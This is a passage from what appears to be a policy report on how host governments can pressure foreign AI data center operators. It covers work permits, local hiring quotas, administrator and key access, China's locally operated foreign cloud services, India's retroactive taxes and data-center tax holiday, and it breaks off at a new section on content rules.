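With six-month permits, the operator needs 40 renewals a year, or about one every nine days, so an application is likely to be pending whenever the government asks for something. Four-year permits would reduce that to five renewals a year and give the operator time to train replacements.

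Short permits also make it easier for the government to apply pressure. Officials usually have to revoke a valid long permit to remove its holder, which is visible and may be open to appeal. If a permit is about to expire, they only have to delay its renewal, and they can blame a backlog. Each concession also keeps staff in place for less time. An operator that gives up something worth $5 million to get its renewals could face the same request eight times in four years, for a total of $40 million.

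Governments have ordinary reasons for issuing short permits, such as checking that a foreigner still has the job that justified entry. A long visa also does not prevent disputes over what work it allows. Many of the workers in Georgia had valid papers, but the factory lost them when agents decided that the papers did not cover the work. An operator therefore needs clear rules on permitted tasks as well as long permits. Kang points out that installation, training, inspection and trial production often overlap in a modern factory, and the same is true of commissioning a data center.

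### Hiring quotas in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

An operator can reduce its need for visas by hiring local people, and some governments require this. In July 2025 Saudi Arabia raised its quota for Saudi citizens in engineering jobs from 25 to 30 percent. The quota applies to private companies with five or more people in those jobs, so a data center operator with 30 engineers would need at least nine Saudis. A company that misses its hiring targets can lose access to labor ministry services, including new work visas and the renewal of existing permits. An operator with too few Saudi engineers could therefore lose some of its foreign ones.

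The Emirati government relies more on fines. Private companies with 50 or more employees have had to raise the Emirati share of their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to reach 10 percent by the end of 2026. The monthly fine for each missing Emirati started at 6,000 dirhams for 2022 and rises by 1,000 a year, reaching 10,000 dirhams (about $2,700) in 2026. At that rate, a company with 100 skilled employees and no Emiratis among them would owe 1.2 million dirhams (about $327,000) a year. A full 100 MW AI site earns that in a little over an hour. The Saudi penalty is much more serious for the operator of such a site, who can't replace a missing specialist with money.

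The Emirati quota does not bind companies in free zones, which have their own company registration and business rules, although the government encourages these companies to hire Emiratis. Saudi Arabia promises more flexible rules on foreign staff in its special economic zones, including one for cloud computing. An exempt operator may still depend on security, cleaning or maintenance contractors that are registered outside the zone and have their own quotas. The government might also narrow the exemption later.

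The case for quotas is reasonable. Data centers use a lot of land and power but employ few people once they open, and without a quota a foreign operator might fill the best jobs from abroad. Local engineers who learn to run one site can go on to work at others or start their own companies. The operator benefits too, since local employees need no visas and are less likely to leave the country. In Georgia, the "vast majority" of the workers who would make the batteries were local, according to Muñoz, and the Koreans were there partly to train them. A quota that takes effect before local workers are trained may only leave jobs empty.

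### Who holds the passwords and the keys

These quotas are general rules with an ordinary purpose, so a company that meets them is not giving in to a threat. They can still shift control of a data center if local employees get administrator rights or keys to the server halls. Someone with keys can remove a drive, connect a device or unplug a power cable.

Suppose that a company has *N* engineers, *a* of whom have administrator rights, and that a share *q* of the engineers must be local. The company can keep every administrator job for foreigners as long as

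*q* ≤ 1 − *a*/*N*.

An operator with 30 engineers, six of them administrators, could reserve administrator rights for foreigners under any local hiring quota up to 80 percent. Saudi Arabia's 30 percent quota would therefore not force it to give a Saudi those rights. Under the same quota, a small contractor whose six engineers all need administrator rights would have to give them to about two Saudis. But an operator that kept local staff out of every important job would defeat the purpose of the quota. The government could then reasonably set a quota for those jobs, which would affect control of the data center much more.

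An employee's nationality affects who can put pressure on them. Everyone at the site has to obey the host country's law, but a foreign engineer can usually leave and ask their home government for help. The Koreans were home eight days after the raid, largely because the South Korean government intervened. A local engineer has no other government to call on and may have parents and children nearby. Officials who wanted access to a system could threaten that engineer's career or relatives, much as some governments have threatened technology companies' local staff to get content removed.

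Hiring foreign administrators does not solve the problem, because their own governments can pressure them too. An American engineer may receive an order from a US court, and a Chinese engineer has to obey Chinese intelligence law. Employees of any nationality can also steal for money. Treating local staff as suspects would be unfair and would make good ones harder to recruit.

Operators can instead limit what any one person can do. They can require two people, ideally in different countries, to approve sensitive actions, and grant administrator rights only for a particular task and a few hours. They can encrypt model weights and keep control of the keys abroad, so that a stolen drive is useless. Automatically copying camera footage and access logs to another country makes it harder to hide what happened. Technicians can replace parts under escort without login rights. These measures also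 protect employees, because there is less point in threatening people who cannot grant access by themselves.

None of this stops a government from switching off the power or ordering the company to hand over access. It works only while the foreign company decides how to run the site and whom to trust with it. China removes that choice by requiring a local company to operate foreign cloud services.

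## China: foreign cloud services run by local license holders

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have offered cloud services in mainland China that Chinese companies operate for them. The foreign company supplies the technology, while the local one holds the license, signs the customer contracts and deals with the authorities. They divided the work this way because China's telecommunications rules restricted who could hold the license. The government began to relax the restriction in 2024, but Amazon's and Microsoft's services still had local operators in late 2026.

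These are general cloud services, not dedicated AI sites. But an AI data center that rented out its chips in China would also be selling computing power to the public, so the same licensing rules would matter to it.

### A license that Americans could not hold

A company needs a value-added telecom permit to sell cloud services in China. Only locally registered companies with less than 50 percent foreign investment can apply for one, according to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025) describes the recent pilot as the first time China had opened the data center and cloud categories to capital from beyond Hong Kong and Macao. If so, an American company could not have held even a 49 percent stake in a licensed operator before the pilot.

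The permit covers selling and running the service, not writing the software behind it, so a foreign company could license its technology to a Chinese permit holder for a fee. Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018) notes that foreign companies often use such arrangements.

### Amazon sells its servers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made its Beijing region generally available to Chinese customers in 2016. A region is a group of data centers that customers use as one location. On August 1 that year, Sinnet, a Beijing company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, announced an agreement to provide the service using Amazon's technology, according to Pandaily's *Amazon Sells AWS China for 2 Billion Yuan Over Compliance Issues*. Amazon still owned servers and other equipment in the Beijing region.

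In November 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy that equipment for up to 2 billion yuan ($301 million), according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017), a Reuters report. AWS said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology, and Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China* reports that it was complying with new regulations. Jiang's *Amazon Sells AWS Assets in China to Comply With Chinese Law* (2017) reports that Sinnet also spoke of improving security and service quality. The 2 billion yuan was a maximum, payable in stages, so it does not show whether Amazon got full value for its machines.

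Amazon kept its software and continued to supply it. A month later it launched a second region, in Ningxia, which another Chinese company, NWCD, operated from the start.

Sinnet's customer agreement names an Amazon subsidiary in Beijing and its affiliates as "technical providers." They develop and maintain the underlying technology but are not parties to the agreement. Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing. Sinnet may look at or hand over a customer's content if the law or a government request requires it. Sinnet promises to notify the customer unless doing so would violate the law or the request, but the agreement contains no promise to notify Amazon.

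In the summer before the sale, for example, Sinnet told Amazon's cloud customers by email to delete tools for getting around China's internet filters, citing requests from the public security and industry ministries. An Amazon spokeswoman said Sinnet was responsible for ensuring that its customers obeyed local law, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Cloud Customers Are Told*.

### Microsoft licenses its software from the start

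Microsoft launched its Azure cloud in China in 2014 through a local operator, Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, which belongs to the Chinese data center company 21Vianet. Microsoft supplies the software, but Blue Cloud runs the service as a physically separate copy of Azure in 21Vianet's data centers, and customers sign with 21Vianet. When Microsoft and 21Vianet extended their partnership in 2018, 21Vianet said the business had more than doubled in each of the previous four years.

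Microsoft says it has no access to the customer data that 21Vianet hosts, a claim that fits the licensing structure. The same guide tells customers with the highest level of support that a senior engineer "from the technology licensor" will contact them about a problem. An engineer can often fix a fault without seeing customers' files, but the arrangement suggests that 21Vianet still needs Microsoft's help to run the service well.

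21Vianet handles the cloud service's dealings with the police. A website owner in China must register with the local public security authority within 30 days of launching, and 21Vianet can suspend sites on its cloud that miss the deadline. According to Microsoft, an assessor authorized by the Ministry of Public Security has also evaluated the security of the whole service.

### Apple moves the data, then the keys

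Apple's iCloud stores photos, messages, contacts and backups for people who own its devices. In 2017 Apple said it would build and run a data center in China with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company that the provincial government of Guizhou co-founded and owns. GCBD was to take over iCloud for mainland users by February 28, 2018. It would then handle the legal and financial relationship with them, according to *How Apple is Paving the Way to a ‘Cloud Dictatorship’ in China* (Lo, 2018). That July, GCBD agreed to move the data to servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned company (The Hacker News, 2021).

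Apple attributed the move to new Chinese regulations. MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021) describes a 2016 law requiring all personal data collected in China to stay there. Microsoft's guide describes narrower rules that cover operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle more than a set amount of personal data. Apple, with millions of Chinese users, would very likely have exceeded any such amount.

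Apple and Chinese officials also disagreed about where to keep the encryption keys, which are needed to read encrypted data. Apple wanted to keep them in the United States, but eventually moved them to China, as the officials wanted.

In a New York Times investigation, Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi (2021) concluded that Apple had "largely ceded control" of the Chinese data centers to the government. They reported that state employees physically managed the computers, that the encryption keys were kept in the same buildings as the data, and that Apple had dropped the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it. Fortune (2021) reports that Apple had also changed its user agreement to make GCBD the legal owner of the data. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, has said the data is safe.

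The investigation is good evidence that officials could get the data and that Apple would find it very hard to stop them, but not that they have read any particular person's messages. Cook's assurance would hold if nobody misused the access, but Apple cannot guarantee that while the keys are in Guizhou.

### Who runs the service and who can stop it

The table shows the three arrangements. Its entries on updates for Microsoft and Apple are inferences from who writes the software and who runs the machines.

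| | Amazon and Sinnet | Microsoft and 21Vianet | Apple and GCBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the machines | Sinnet, after the 2017 sale | 21Vianet owns the data centers | Apple built the Guizhou site; China Telecom owns other servers |
| Signs with customers | Sinnet | 21Vianet | GCBD |
| Holds the keys | A key service in China that Sinnet operates and customers control | Customers can manage their own in Azure's key service | Stored in the Chinese data centers |
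| Applies updates | Amazon writes them, Sinnet installs them | Microsoft writes them, 21Vianet probably installs them | Apple writes the software; who installs it is unclear |
| Answers the police | Sinnet | 21Vianet | GCBD, as legal owner of the data |

The choice of users passed to the local companies more completely than the other four decisions that make up effective control. Sinnet has to verify each customer's identity, and a business needs a Chinese business license to open an account. Amazon's customers elsewhere can't log in with their existing accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Web Services FAQs*. Sinnet can turn away a customer that lacks a required government approval.

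Customers choose what runs on the machines, within limits that the two companies and the state each set. Amazon decides which new products to offer its partners. It added 277 services and features to the Chinese regions between January and mid-November 2026, including tools for building AI agents, according to IT168's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级 助力全球化企业智赢AI时代* (2026). Sinnet can remove content without warning if the government orders it to, and its service terms require customers who offer generative AI to the public to complete the government's filings first.

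Neither company can keep the service running alone. Sinnet has the license, the buildings and the servers, but it depends on Amazon's software. Amazon can't lawfully operate the service without a license holder. Sinnet could end the service in an afternoon by switching off the servers. Amazon could end it more slowly by withholding updates. The existing software would probably keep working for a while, but nobody would fix its security holes and its features would become increasingly outdated.

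Sinnet's contract allows for that possibility. Sinnet must give 30 days' notice when it simply chooses to end a customer's contract, but it may terminate immediately if its relationship with a technology partner ends. The customer would then have no contractual right to the 30 days that departing customers normally get to retrieve their data.

The income reaches the local company first, but Sinnet seems to keep little of it. In the first half of 2026, its cloud segment brought in 2.1 billion yuan at a gross margin of 8 percent, compared with 23 percent for its data center segment, according to Huatai Securities' *Awaiting Earnings Release From New AIDC Projects* (2026). That left the cloud segment about 170 million yuan after direct costs. Payments to Amazon for technology may well be one of the largest of those costs, but the segment includes an unrelated subsidiary, so the figures can't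 establish how Sinnet and Amazon divide the money. But they are consistent with Amazon still collecting much of the income from machines it no longer owns.

### What a promise about keys covers

The local operators also took over physical and administrator access, and encryption is the main limit on what they can do with it. When Amazon introduced its key management service in China, AWS (2019) said it had designed the service so that nobody, including its operators, could retrieve a customer's master keys in readable form. The keys stay inside hardware security modules, sealed devices that encrypt and decrypt data without releasing the key.

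Even if this promise holds, someone could still read the data, because a module will decrypt a file for anyone whose request the surrounding system approves. Amazon wrote the system used in Beijing, and Sinnet operates it. If Sinnet could change the permissions, or Amazon could weaken the check, either might be able to decrypt files without extracting a key. Both companies presumably have safeguards against this, but customers have to take them largely on trust.

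Customers in China also have less information about the service's security than customers elsewhere. AWS's technical guide *Amazon Key Management Service* says that the modules in China are certified by the Chinese cryptography regulator but have not gone through the American government's validation program. Amazon's published account of the service's cryptography does not describe the Chinese version. Customers in China can't connect their own key store, which Amazon allows in other countries, or copy a key from China to a region abroad. They can create a key elsewhere and import it, but that puts a working copy in China.

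A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them before upload and keeping the key at home. This does not protect files that the customer wants to process in the data center, because ordinary processors can only work on decrypted data. Similarly, a foreign AI company could store an encrypted copy of its model in a Chinese data center without much risk, but to answer users' questions it would have to load the weights into the chips' memory. Unless the chips could keep that memory encrypted, a local operator with administrator rights might be able to copy the weights, and the company could not get them back by withholding later updates.

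Control over updates gives an AI company less leverage than it gives Amazon. Sinnet's customers have built their systems around hundreds of Amazon products, and no other supplier could replace them all quickly. An operator that lost access to one company's AI model could install another's on the same chips, and many customers might accept the substitute.

### Full foreign ownership, in some places and for some services

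In April 2024 the industry ministry announced a pilot program that allows full foreign ownership of companies providing data center services, internet access and some other online services. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits* describes it as a real opening of a restricted market. The pilot areas are in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. News, publishing, video and cultural services are still excluded, according to UNCTAD, and every company needs a permit from the ministry.

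Ma (2025) reports that China issued the first 13 permits in February 2025 to subsidiaries of companies such as Siemens, HSBC and Airbus. By that summer Beijing had ten approved companies, 40 percent of the national total, so there were about 25 nationwide. Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026) reports that 166 companies had received approval by early June 2026 and that they may serve customers throughout China.

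A manufacturer or bank with such a permit can sell online services connected to its main business. The four Shanghai companies in the first batch planned services such as digital healthcare, financial technology and staffing. Competing with China's own cloud companies would be a much larger undertaking, and analysts quoted in Communications Today's *China opens telecom pilot programmes to foreign firms amid US curbs* expected only a limited effect on the domestic market.

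Amazon and Microsoft have not used the pilot to take back their main services. Sinnet and NWCD were still operating Amazon's two regions in November 2026, and Microsoft's website still describes Azure in China as independently operated by the 21Vianet subsidiary. The two companies may have good reason not to take over. They would have to buy back equipment, move thousands of contracts and answer the police themselves, under a program that the government still calls a pilot. American export controls would still limit which chips they could install.

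### Does local ownership give the state control?

Sinnet told customers to delete their circumvention tools in the summer of 2017, before it bought Amazon's servers. It acted as the licensed operator, and its power over customers did not depend on owning the hardware. Supporters and critics of local ownership rules both tend to assume that a local owner puts the state in charge, but the Chinese cases support only a weaker claim.

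Foreign companies without a local operator also obeyed. In the same week, Apple removed similar tools from its Chinese app store, which it ran itself, citing new licensing rules. The government could make Apple comply because Apple wanted to keep doing business in China. A wholly foreign-owned data center under the pilot would be in a similar position, since according to UNCTAD it will be subject to the same laws as domestic companies. The ministry's 166 permits suggest that officials do not think they need a Chinese owner in every case.

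A local operator mainly lets the government control a service more easily and quietly. If police want a user's files from an American company, its lawyers may object, American law may forbid the transfer, and someone may tell a journalist. But GCBD is a Chinese company that owns the data under the user agreement and answers to a provincial government. Officials can request files from it directly, and Apple may never find out. The foreign company loses the chance to refuse, which matters even if it would usually have complied.

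The state's leverage also depends on who owns the local company. As GCBD's shareholder, the state can instruct the company's managers. Sinnet has outside investors and a valuable partnership to protect, so it has some reason to resist a request that would frighten off customers, although it could hardly defy the ministry that licenses it.

Ownership gives the state much less influence over the technology. It does not let Chinese officials tell Amazon's engineers what code to write. It may also make the best equipment harder to get, because a rule that put a Chinese company in charge of an AI site would bring the site under the American limits on chip sales to Chinese companies.

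### A condition of entry, or a demand after the money is spent

Microsoft knew in 2014 that it would need a local operator to enter the Chinese cloud market, and it could have stayed out without losing anything it already had. The requirement was costly and arguably unfair, since Chinese cloud companies faced no equivalent limit at home, but as a condition of entry it does not meet the definition of coercion used here.

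By 2017 the limit on foreign ownership was long-standing, and Amazon had brought in Sinnet to operate the service. Amazon seems to have thought, or hoped, that it could still own the machines. When new regulations ruled that out, the equipment was in place and customers were using it, so Amazon had more to lose by refusing than Microsoft had in 2014. The rules were general, and there is no public evidence that officials made a separate demand of Amazon, so this too looks like regulation.

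The dispute over Apple's keys comes closest to coercion. Officials wanted something specific, Apple resisted, and both sides knew how much Apple depended on making and selling its devices in China. Public accounts describe no explicit threat, but officials may not have needed to make one because Apple had so much at stake outside the data center.

An invented example shows how much timing is worth. It uses the 100 MW AI site from the Thai case, with $2 billion of chips that last four years. Two years after opening, the chips are worth about $1 billion to a company that can use them on site. The government then announces that only local companies may own them. If the foreign owner could clear $600 million by shipping the chips abroad, after freight, lost time and the search for another building, it should accept any local offer above that. If several license holders bid, the price may approach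 $1 billion. With only one bidder and a short deadline, the owner could lose nearly $400 million. A host that also controlled chip exports, as Malaysia does, could delay the shipment and push the price lower still.

If the company had known the rule beforehand, it would have asked a local partner to buy the chips or built in another country. It would have given up some control and profit, but none of the $400 million. The local partner would also have had to compete for the business.

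Later investors may respond to such a change by using a local partner from the start, as Amazon did in Ningxia. The pilot carries a similar risk, since a foreign company that builds a wholly owned site under it could be forced to sell if the government ended the pilot without protecting existing owners. India raised the same kind of worry about taxes when it changed its law to cover deals that foreign investors had already completed.

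## India: tax demands on past deals and a tax holiday to 2047

In 2012 India amended its income tax law to cover certain share sales between foreign companies as far back as 1962. It used the change to pursue the phone company Vodafone and the oil company Cairn Energy for billions of dollars, lost to both in arbitration, and gave up the claims in 2021. In 2026 it offered foreign cloud companies an exemption from income tax until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. A company that accepts the offer relies on Indian governments to keep the exemption in place for 21 years.

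### Vodafone: one share in the Cayman Islands

In 2007 the Hutchison telecommunications group sold Vodafone a single share in a Cayman Islands company for about $11.1 billion. That company's subsidiaries, together with some Indian entities, held 67 percent of an Indian mobile phone operator. Hutchison gained about $9.5 billion before tax, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award of 21 December 2020* (2020), which decided Cairn's case and also recounts Vodafone's. India's tax department believed that Vodafone, as the buyer, should have withheld Indian tax from the price, and in September 2007 it told Vodafone to explain why it had not.

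The law taxed gains from the transfer of a capital asset located in India. Vodafone argued that the asset it had bought was in the Cayman Islands, and the tax department argued that it could look through the share to the underlying Indian business. The Bombay High Court sided with the department in 2010, but the Supreme Court ruled for Vodafone on January 20, 2012.

Eight weeks later the government introduced a bill to override the ruling. Under the bill, a share in a foreign company "shall always be deemed to have been situated in India" if the share derived its value substantially from Indian assets. The bill became law on May 28, 2012, and applied retroactively from April 1, 1962. Two years earlier, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had assured his British counterpart in writing that India did not tax retrospectively.

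### Cairn: a reorganization in 2006 and a bill in 2016

Cairn, a British company, had explored for oil in India since 1996 and found a very large field in Rajasthan in 2004. In 2006 it brought its Indian business, held through 27 foreign subsidiaries, under a new Indian company, which it then listed on the Bombay Stock Exchange. As part of the reorganization, a British Cairn company transferred its shares in a Jersey holding company to the new Indian company. When tax officials examined Cairn's 2009 and 2011 sales of shares in the Indian company, they did not suggest that Cairn owed tax on the 2006 transfer.

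In January 2014 the tax authorities reopened the matter and froze Cairn's remaining stake of about 10 percent, then worth roughly $1 billion, which Cairn had been planning to sell. The final assessment two years later was for $1.6 billion in tax, or about $4.4 billion with interest and penalties, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL tribunal finds India in breach of India–UK BIT*, a case summary from a Canadian research institute. By September 2015 the frozen shares, which Cairn could not sell, had lost almost 60 percent of their value, largely because the price of oil had fallen.

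After Cairn began arbitration, India seized its shares and dividends, sold about 99 percent of the shares, and kept a tax refund it owed the company on another matter, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Cairn Energy v India Saga* (2021). The tribunal ruled in December 2020 that India had denied Cairn fair and equitable treatment. It accepted that a state may sometimes tax retroactively, but found that India had no specific public purpose for doing so here and that Cairn could not have planned for a tax that did not yet exist. It ordered India to pay about $1.23 billion plus interest, including $984 million for the shares. It did not rule on whether India had expropriated the shares.

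| | Vodafone | Cairn |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | Bought a Cayman company in 2007 | Reorganized its own Indian business in 2006 |
| Tax demand | About $2 billion | $1.6 billion, or $4.4 billion with interest and penalties |
| First move against the company | September 2007 | January 2014 |
| Arbitral award | September 2020 | December 2020 |
| Wait for the award | 13 years | Almost 7 years |

AOG Digital's *Cairn Energy Wins $1.2 B Tax Arbitration Case Against Indian Gov't* reports the Vodafone award and the size of that demand. In 2021 Parliament ended the demands on deals that predated the 2012 law. Cairn agreed to drop its claims, and in 2022 India refunded it 79 billion rupees, according to ATB Legal's *Cairn wins* (2020, since updated). The refund, about $1.05 billion, was less than the award even before interest and came eight years after the freeze.

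### India's case for the tax

India had a good argument for taxing gains like Hutchison's. The Cayman share was valuable because of customers and a network in India. If owners can avoid Indian tax by selling an offshore holding company, the tax falls only on those who hold their Indian assets directly, including most Indians. At 20 percent, the rate officials applied to Cairn's 2011 sale, the tax on Hutchison's gain would have been $1.9 billion.

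Other countries tax such sales too. Since 2003 the model tax treaty of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has let a country tax the sale of a foreign company that gets more than half its value from land and buildings there. India had even drafted a more careful rule of its own. A 2010 bill would have applied only if at least half of the company's assets by value were in India. The taxable gain would have been

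*A* × *B* / *C*,

where *A* is the seller's whole gain, *B* the value of the company's Indian assets and *C* the value of all its assets. A seller that made $1 billion on a company with 60 percent of its assets in India would have owed tax on $600 million. A parliamentary committee wanted to exempt reorganizations within a group, which might have covered much of what Cairn did.

The weak part of India's case was that it applied the 2012 law to earlier deals. Its lawyers told the Cairn tribunal that the law merely clarified the old one, and that Cairn had arranged its deals to avoid tax. The tribunal rejected both arguments. India still taxes indirect sales made since 2012, though a 2015 amendment limits the tax to sales of companies that hold at least half their value in India, where those Indian assets are worth more than 100 million rupees (about $1.1 million). An investor that sells an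 offshore company whose main asset is an Indian data center can therefore expect a tax bill.

### The exemption for foreign cloud companies

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced the tax holiday in her February 2026 budget. By late March she put data center investment already under way at $70 billion, according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). Without the holiday, tax officials may argue that a foreign cloud company using servers in India has a "permanent establishment" (a taxable presence) there, and claim tax on part of the profit it makes from customers elsewhere. The holiday should remove this risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*.

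Parliament enacted the exemption in the Finance Act 2026 and relaxed it in August. The table is based on the Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), which sets out the old and new text.

| Condition | Finance Act 2026 | After the August amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | Needed the central government to name it | No approval needed |
| Data center | Needed an approved scheme and a listing by the IT ministry | No listing needed, but the government can set other conditions by rule |
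| Who runs the data center | An Indian company that owns it | An Indian company that owns or leases it |
| What the foreign company may own or operate | None of the center's physical infrastructure or resources | Same |
| Customers in India | All sales must go through an Indian reseller | Same |
| Last tax year | Ends March 31, 2047 | Same |

The president assented to the amendment on August 17, according to The New Indian Express' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026). It applies from April 1, so India has again changed its tax law retroactively, this time in the investors' favor. The government does not appear to have issued any of the further conditions for data centers by early December.

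Under the reseller rule, a bank in Mumbai must buy the foreign company's cloud services through an Indian reseller. PIB, the Indian government's press office, says this keeps domestic sales taxable in India.

India also taxes the data center's operator, which may belong to the same group as the foreign cloud company. If the foreign company pays its Indian affiliate on the basis of cost, tax officials will accept a profit of 15 percent on those costs, according to the government explanation reproduced in TaxGuru's *FAQs* (2026). An affiliate with annual costs of $800 million would report a profit of $120 million and, at a tax rate of roughly 25 percent, pay about $30 million. Unlike China, whose licensing rules limited foreign shareholders, India mainly wants a local company that it can tax and regulate.

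### How an exemption becomes a lever

Before August, officials decided which companies to name for the exemption, so they could have used it to bargain with each one. Removing that step made the exemption more automatic, but the power to set further conditions by rule could give officials bargaining power again. The industry association Nasscom had asked that the exemption not become a way to impose "investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions unrelated to the tax question," according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). A rule that required Indian-made servers, or a reserved share of chips for Indian start-ups, would be the kind of condition Nasscom wanted to avoid.

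The existing wording could also let an auditor challenge a company's exemption. A cloud company normally uses administrator rights over the servers to manage its software from abroad. An inspector could ask whether that amounts to operating the data center's "resources," which would break a condition of the exemption. All sales to users in India must also go through a reseller, so on a literal reading a company could lose its exemption over one direct sale. Such a sale may be hard to avoid if, for example, an American customer's staff use the service from an office in Bengaluru. Tax lawyers Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026) also found in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the Finance Act had left several questions open.

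Courts can also change the value of a tax promise. After the Supreme Court ruled against the American investment firm Tiger Global over its sale of shares in the retailer Flipkart, India's tax board began asking foreign investors for more documents when they claim tax treaty relief, according to the Free Press Journal's *CBDT Notifies New Tax Treaty Rules For Foreign Investors*.

Suppose a foreign company makes a profit of $400 million a year from a 100 MW site in India, and India would tax all of that profit without the exemption. The rate for foreign companies is 35 percent, or 38.22 percent with the surcharge and the health and education levy that large ones pay, so the tax would be about $153 million a year. If the exemption ended in March 2042, five years early, the company would pay an unexpected $764 million over those five years.

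That risk would hardly affect the decision to build. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the five extra tax bills are worth only about $126 million in 2026, because they are so far away. By 2042 they would be imminent. If the government then threatened to end the exemption unless the company provided reserved capacity at a cost of $200 million, the company should agree if it thought the chance of losing the exemption was above 26 percent ($200 million ÷ $764 million).

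The company's real loss might be smaller. India might be able to treat only half the profit as earned there, which would raise the threshold to 52 percent. The company's home country might let it subtract Indian tax from its tax bill there. The company could also stop replacing its chips in India, which would limit its exposure to the few years its existing chips would last.

Repealing the exemption would hurt the government too. Parliament can't easily repeal it for only one company, so repeal would anger every cloud company in India. An audit affects only the company that officials choose, so it is the more practical threat.

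### Four kinds of tax pressure

| Tool | Can officials aim it at one company? | Effect on a site that is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Higher general rate | No | Takes income |
| Tax on one industry | Only if the industry is small | Depends on what it taxes |
| Retroactive demand | Yes, in practice | Takes past income, unless officials offer to drop it for a favor |
| Audit or frozen account | Yes | Can stop payments and force a settlement |

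A general tax on profit gives the operator no reason to use its machines differently. If training earns a site $400 million a year and inference earns it $300 million, training still earns more after a 38 percent tax, $247 million compared with $185 million. The tax does affect whether the company buys the next set of chips and where it puts them. Home governments can influence those decisions too, and the United States has tried to by threatening to tax companies that build abroad.

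A tax on one industry's profits works in the same way, but a tax on its activity can change what the industry does. Kazakhstan's tax on the electricity cryptocurrency miners used made every hour of mining more expensive. A host could tax chip-hours sold to foreign customers and exempt those sold to local ones, which would push the operator to serve more local customers without the government having to demand it.

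A retroactive tax demand cannot change a company's past decisions. Vodafone could not go back and withhold the tax, and Cairn could not go back and structure its listing differently. But such a demand gives other investors a reason to stay away or insist on better terms. Officials could also use it to pressure a company by offering to waive it in return for something else. There is no public evidence that India did this to either company, and it seems to have wanted only the money.

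A freeze works faster than the other tools because it takes effect before the dispute is decided. Officials froze Cairn's shares two years before they finished calculating its tax bill. The freeze cost Cairn a great deal of money, but it gave India no new say over how the oil fields ran because Cairn had already sold control of them.

A frozen bank account could do more harm to a data center, because the operator might be unable to pay for electricity. At Thai prices, a 100 MW site needs about $10 million a month for power. Suppose the operator faces a $300 million tax demand and has an even chance of defeating it. It would normally pay up to $150 million to settle. If the freeze would also stop the site for a month and lose it nearly $200 million in revenue, fighting the demand would cost nearly $350 million on average, so the operator would do better to pay the full $300 million. The foreign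 parent could try to pay the electricity bill itself, so the threat works best where officials can also block that payment.

### What a damaged reputation cost India

Indian politicians recognized the damage well before they repaired it. The Bharatiya Janata Party won the 2014 election with a manifesto that accused its predecessors of "tax terrorism." In January 2015 the press quoted its finance minister, Arun Jaitley, as saying the 2012 law had "scared away investors." But the government had promised restraint only in new cases, and the tax department kept pursuing Cairn's. Cairn received its $1.6 billion demand on February 4, 2016, ten days before the Financial Times quoted Prime Minister Narendra Modi promising not to resort to retrospective taxation.

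Parliament passed the repeal only after India had lost two arbitrations and Cairn had begun trying to enforce its award. It is therefore hard to tell whether India's reputation or the cost of the disputes mattered more. The government may have cared about both, since a public fight over unpaid awards would have reminded investors of the original law.

The refund to Cairn looks small beside the investment India now wants. If distrust of India's tax system raised the return investors required on $70 billion of data centers by half a percentage point, it would cost them, or India, $350 million a year, which would add up to about the size of the refund in three years. The half point is an assumption, but it suggests why a government might give back a billion dollars it had already collected. The refund took nine years, though, so an operator under pressure can't count on the government to reverse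 itself in time.

### Contracts that freeze the tax terms

Investors in mines and oil fields often ask the host government for a stabilization clause, a contract term that protects them from later changes in the law. One version freezes the rules, so the investor keeps paying the taxes in force at signing. Another allows the law to change but requires the state to compensate the investor for the loss. In the example above, the state would pay the company about $153 million for each year of lost exemption.

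India's tax holiday is part of an ordinary statute, which a later parliament can amend, and the statute does not provide for compensation if that happens. A cloud company might negotiate a contract with an Indian state over land or power, but states do not control the tax on company profits, so the company would need a promise from the central government. Even that promise might not stop Parliament from changing the law, but it would strengthen a claim for damages, since arbitrators have treated a specific promise to an investor differently from a general rule.

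The company would also need somewhere to bring the claim. Cairn relied on a 1994 investment treaty between India and Britain. India has since ended that treaty and most of its other older ones, although investments made before a treaty ended keep some protection for a time. India's 2016 model treaty also excludes tax measures. American companies, which dominate the cloud business, have long had no investment treaty with India. An arbitration clause in the contract therefore matters more to a new investor than it did to Cairn.

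These clauses constrain governments not yet elected and may lock the host into a bad bargain for decades. A clause that lets the law change but compensates the investor is easier to defend than one that freezes the law completely. If either kind covers only taxes, the host can still change its other laws, including those on what a hosted AI model may output to its users.

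## Content rules for hosted AI models: from threatened staff to local versions

Content rules affect what runs on the machines and what it may tell people, which is one of the five decisions that make up effective control. An operator can keep its legal title, customers and income and still lose part of its control over that decision. Governments made content demands of app stores and social networks before AI companies, and Russia's treatment of Google and Apple in 2021 shows how far a government may go.

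### Russia, 2021: threats against employees

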